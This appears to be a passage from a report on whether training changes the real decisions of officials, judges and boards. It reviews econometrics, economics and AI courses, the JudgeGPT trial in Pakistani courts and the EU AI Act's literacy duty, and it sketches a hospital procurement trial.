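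As a cheaper method, officials could record a provisional decision after reading the documents and a final one after seeing the test results. If the two almost never differ, the tests have little effect on decisions, however good the tests are. If they often differ, the outside team can check whether the changes were improvements. The agency should also record what the developer did about each finding, because under a voluntary system the developer may not have to follow the official's decision.

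An agency could check for the incentive that Behn and colleagues found by testing each model itself and comparing the result with the developer's score. If developers' scores are about two points too low for models far from a danger threshold, and ten points too low for models just under one, the threshold is probably affecting how thoroughly developers test. An agency that only reads documents can't make this comparison.

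## Whether training changes what decision makers decide

Most boards and ministries have to work with the people they already have, so many of them turn to courses. A director with a career in hospital finance might spend two days learning how companies test AI models. She may learn, for instance, that 300 tests without a failure are weak evidence about failure rates below 1%, and she may become more confident in her own judgement. On a questionnaire, she may choose to delay a hypothetical release, and at a board meeting she may vote differently on a real one. Only the vote affects anyone outside the company, but it is harder to measure than her knowledge, confidence or questionnaire answers, and a course can change all of those without changing her vote.

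Many evaluations test what participants know after training but not whether their decisions change. Kayani and Shah's *Strengthening Judicial Independence* describes a four-hour economics course that about 180 Pakistani judges took over two days in December 2025. A random half took a multiple-choice test of "judicial rationality" before the course, and the rest took it afterwards. The course significantly improved scores in at least one of the statistical models. On this basis, Kayani and Shah recommend economics training at every judicial academy in the country, but a test taken straight after a lecture can't show how judges will rule months later.

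### A course in cause and effect

A much better experiment took place at a Pakistani academy that prepares elite civil servants for their posts. The participants had only just entered service and were about 27 on average, although *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) calls them deputy ministers and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well past the start of their careers. They were certainly able, since about 200 of the 15,000 people who sit the exam each year win these posts.

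In October 2020 each participant chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* explains how to tell whether a policy caused a result, using randomised trials and methods designed to imitate them. *Mindsight* is a self-help book, which served as a placebo. A lottery then assigned the books. Those who had chosen *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60% chance of receiving it, and those who had chosen *Mindsight* had a 15% chance of receiving *Mastering 'Metrics* instead. The researchers accounted for each person's original choice, because otherwise they would partly have been comparing keen students with reluctant ones.

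Both groups then did the same amount of work. Each participant wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and a 1,500-word essay on how they would use it in their job. In March 2021 they attended an online session with a video lecture by an author of their book, talks by the best students and a discussion. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and the top essays won vouchers worth up to $150. A control group that did nothing would have been a poor comparison, since people may try harder at everything after someone takes an interest in them.

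The course increased knowledge. About six months later, the trained group scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the academy's public policy exam and 0.8 higher on its research methods exam. These gains would move an average student to about the 69th percentile in public policy and the 79th in research methods. The academy set the exams for its own purposes, and the results affected students' postings, so students had good reason to try. However, the research methods exam covered some of the same statistics as the book, and any decent textbook should improve scores on that material.

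Scores for teamwork did not change. The course changed attitudes about as much among people with below-average maths scores as among the rest, which is encouraging for directors with little maths background, such as some who trained as lawyers.

### Answers on a form and requests for money

In May 2021 the researchers asked the officials in both groups to imagine running Kuchlak, a poor district in Balochistan, with enough money either to treat schoolchildren for worms or to put a computer lab in every school. The officials stated how much they would pay for three kinds of information, before and after reading a summary of a randomised trial of deworming. The table shows the amounts they would take from public funds, in Pakistani rupees.

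| Information | Untrained group, before | Difference made by training, before | Untrained group, after | Difference made by training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial | 225,000 | +757,000 | 929,000 | +1,391,000 |
| Correlational data on local schools | 110,000 | −54,000 | 94,000 | −35,000 |
| Advice from a senior bureaucrat | 168,000 | No clear difference | 116,000 | No clear difference |

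Mehmood and colleagues report that training raised willingness to pay for trials by 300%, which is roughly the increase measured before participants read the summary. After reading it, the untrained group offered about four times as much as before, and training added about 150% to that larger sum. Officials also said they would spend about $10 more of their own money on a trial. But nobody had to pay anything, which makes it easier to offer large amounts.

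The offers for correlational data are harder to interpret. Everyone had already read in the question that schools with computer labs had higher test scores than schools with deworming, so they had little more to learn by buying the data. But both groups read the same question, so the gap between their offers probably does reflect distrust of that kind of evidence. Training didn't reduce demand for senior officials' advice, which suggests that people can learn to weigh evidence without losing interest in what experts think.

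The summary reported that deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. The officials had first guessed about 5% on average. Those who had taken the course moved their guesses towards 13%, while most of the others kept theirs and some moved further away. Among trained officials whose first guesses were below 13%, the share choosing deworming rose from about 40% to 80%. The form had recommended the computer labs "given IT is the future", so these officials were not simply trying to please the researchers.

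The change is impressive, but it may not be the one a board needs. The summary gave no margin of error and no information about what computer labs achieve, although labs were one of the officials' two options. The officials also never saw a badly run trial that they should have rejected. The experiment therefore shows that people who have learned to value randomised trials will act on one, but not that they can tell a good trial from a bad one. A director with similar training might be too impressed by any safety summary that mentions random assignment.

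In an updated account with the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report the decisions the officials made in their jobs a year after the course. Those who had taken it were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies with evidence from a randomised trial, and they recommended three times as much money. The course had no effect on recommendations for policies without such evidence.

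This result is narrower than it sounds. The data cover three policies: deworming, renovating schools and renovating orphanages (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022). "Policies with evidence" therefore means deworming, and the researchers had supplied the evidence for it themselves. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer also registered the study's hypotheses in December 2022, months after Mehmood (2022) had announced the result in a conference abstract. The officials were asking the finance ministry for money, not yet spending it. Even so, they signed real requests a year after the course, and few studies of training follow participants through to real decisions that long afterwards.

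A second experiment could show whether trained officials distinguish strong evidence from weak. Half of its 230 tax officers took the econometrics course and half took a placebo course. Each officer also received a one-page summary of a study in which reminder letters increased tax payments. A randomly chosen half read about a randomised trial, and the rest read about a correlational study. If trained officers send more letters after reading about the trial but not after reading about the correlational study, they have learned to tell strong evidence from weak. Sending more in both cases would mean they had only become more receptive to research in general. By January 2023 the team had collected the data but not analysed them, and no results seem to have appeared since.

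Even without training, officials sometimes act on evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors, telling a random group of them about research on reminder letters. Those mayors' municipalities became more likely to send the letters. The mayors lacked access to the research more than the ability to use it. However, reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and one briefing seems less likely to persuade a company to give up a product launch.

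### Judges who ruled as they had been taught

From 1976 to 1999, almost half of America's federal judges attended an intensive economics course, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared the same judges' decisions before and after they attended, using published opinions from the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences.

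After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and issued more conservative rulings in economic cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favoured laxer enforcement of competition law. They also imposed more and longer criminal sentences. According to The Intercept (2018), which reported on an early draft, votes against labour and environmental agencies rose suddenly after judges attended. Judges who had never attended also began to use more economic language after they happened to sit on cases with judges who had.

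Judges chose whether to apply, so those already becoming more conservative might have been more likely to sign up. But the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, and it usually had more applicants than places, which it filled in order of application. Ash and colleagues found similar results when they controlled for many features that predicted when a judge would attend. This makes it fairly likely that the course caused much of the change.

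It is much less clear whether the rulings got better. The judges may have learned something true about the costs of regulation, or they may have absorbed their teachers' opinions along with the economics, and there is no list of correct rulings to check against. But the study is good evidence that a course can change the serious decisions of experienced professionals and tends to move them toward what it teaches.

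*Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), by the team that ran the econometrics trial, found the same pattern when junior ministers in Pakistan were taught a very different lesson, that empathy is useful. Altruism rose by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for the minister's own blood type.

A survey of judges also suggests that training affects decisions, but it is much weaker evidence. *Judges & Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 164 judges from 39 American states who had taken part in programmes at the National Judicial College. Judges with more forensic training reported excluding a larger share of forensic evidence. Training may have made them stricter, but judges who already doubted such evidence may also have sought more training. Some may work in courts where defence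 lawyers challenge forensic evidence more often.

The judges were also estimating from memory. On average, they estimated that 14.7% of past cases had a hearing on whether to admit evidence, and that they excluded forensic evidence in 13.5%. If both figures refer to the same cases, about nine in ten hearings ended in exclusion, which seems too high. Stricter judges are also not necessarily better ones. In Kovera and McAuliff's study, judges rejected most of the research they saw but were no more likely to admit sound studies than flawed ones.

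### Who teaches officials about AI

All this matters more if the teacher has a stake in what officials decide. In August 2026 Pakistan's technology ministry launched a programme for senior officials with Alibaba Cloud, which sells AI services. The programme aims to speed up the adoption of AI across government, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector with Alibaba Cloud* (2026). The ministry also plans to train 10,000 officials in AI with the help of "leading industry partners", according to Kaleem's *MoITT to train 10,000 officials in AI skills* (2026). Such courses may well be accurate and useful, but a supplier has little reason to teach officials how to turn down its products. Campaign groups that teach officials likewise have little reason to explain when a model is safe enough.

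Mehmood, Naseer and Chen have tested the effect of changing the theme of an AI course. In October 2021 they registered a plan, *Training Policymakers in AI*, to randomly assign 300 deputy ministers to three groups of 100. One group would attend a workshop on the benefits of AI for policymaking, another one on its harms, and a control group would get no training.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports what appear to be the results of this trial. The AI workshops made senior officials more willing to adopt AI and increased the funding they allocated to digital projects. Exposure to what the researchers call "AI fairness activism", which was also randomly assigned, reduced both. On an online platform, citizens gave higher ratings to the efforts of officials who had taken the AI training, especially in land disputes, and lower ratings to those of officials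 exposed to the activism.

So the emphasis of a short course can raise or lower real budgets. The trial doesn't show which group spent the money better, because nobody checked whether each digital project was worth funding, which is the most important question for a board. The invented figures below show how a course can change many decisions without improving the board's judgement.

| Course | Sound safety claims approved | Flawed safety claims approved | Gap |
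|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Taught by an AI developer | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Taught by campaigners | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Practice with claims of both kinds | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

A researcher who counted only approvals would conclude that the developer's course and the campaigners' course both had a large effect. But directors who took either course are no better at telling sound claims from flawed ones than directors who took neither. Directors who took the campaigners' course approve fewer dangerous products and also fewer safe ones. That may be worthwhile if the danger is severe enough, but a board could get the same result by raising its standard for approval.

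### Teaching judges to use an AI assistant

The largest recent trial of AI training took place in Pakistan's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that can search Pakistani laws and rulings. They assigned 1,559 trial judges at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got the assistant and a course on how to use it in their work.
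- 180 judges got the assistant and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

The specific course was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It taught judges what the assistant does well, and repeatedly told them to check its answers against the sources because it can invent citations. Judges who took it used the assistant about four times as much as those who had the assistant and the general course, and kept using it for longer. They also made more requests to improve or summarise text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

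Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 1,848 a year, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed does not seem to have come from careless rulings. However, people may accept a bad ruling because they can't afford to appeal.

This result is more encouraging for training than the experiments with explanations were. The judges moved towards tasks that suited the tool better, rather than just becoming more enthusiastic about it. However, a judge who asks it half as many legal questions but believes every answer may still be relying on it too much. Researchers could test for this by planting some wrong answers. They should also ask the judges how many they thought they had caught, because a course full of warnings might leave people believing that they can no longer be fooled.

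The judges were deciding whether to use the assistant themselves. A board's decision is more like the earlier one to bring the assistant into the courts, which had been made before the first lecture.

### The duty to train in Europe

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, knew enough about AI. How much was enough depended on what people already knew and where they would use the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would replace this requirement with one for the Commission and national governments to encourage organisations to train people.

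Neither version requires anyone to pass a test. A company could comply with the original wording by giving every employee a sensible course, and never learn whether they made better decisions afterwards. The wording is also aimed at people who deal with the operation and use of AI systems, which may not include a director who votes on releasing a model but never uses it. Her mistakes could do far more damage than those of an employee who drafts letters with it.

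People who run courses for officials often collect little evidence about the courses' effects. *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers* draws on classes that the Qhala Trust ran for policymakers and regulators in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with 30 to 60 people in each programme. Its lessons come from session observations, participants' feedback and teachers' reflections. This evidence can help teachers improve later classes. But participants can't report whether they will resist a persuasive sales pitch six months later, and they may give the highest ratings to the course that made them feel most confident.

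### A trial with real purchases

None of the studies described here measures whether training improves decisions to deploy an AI system. The closest is the Pakistani AI trial, where the officials' budgets changed but nobody assessed the projects. A better trial is feasible, though probably not with AI developers, since there are too few of them. Hospitals would be a good place to start because hundreds of them consider the same AI products, such as programs that read scans or write up consultations.

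Researchers would randomly assign hospitals' purchasing committees to one of two courses of equal length. In one, the committee would practise judging past safety claims, some sound and some flawed, and find out after each attempt whether it had been right. The other would be a placebo course on something useful but unrelated, such as negotiating contracts. For the next year, the researchers would record every AI product each committee considered, whether the hospital bought it, and what conditions the hospital set. Before each vote, members would write down how likely they thought the product was to perform as promised.

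Meanwhile, outside specialists would test the products without knowing which committees had taken which course. They would need to test each version only once, however many hospitals were considering it. The researchers could then compare trained and untrained committees that considered the same product, much as Behn and colleagues compared two banks' estimates for the same borrower. If the specialists found a danger to patients, they would have to warn every hospital at once, and the researchers would count only the decisions made before the warning.

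Suppose untrained committees buy 60% of flawed products and trained ones buy 40%. Researchers would need about 95 decisions on flawed products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more if some committees make several of those decisions. If each committee considers four products a year and one is flawed, they would need a little over 100 hospitals in each group. Adding two more courses, one taught by a developer and one by critics, would double the number of hospitals but show how much the teacher matters.

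The researchers should also count purchases of sound products, and compare the first three months with the last three to see whether the effect fades. The members' written estimates would show whether training had improved their judgment or only made them more confident. If trained members all passed the exam but gave flawed products a 90% chance of working, while untrained members gave them 70%, the course would have done harm.
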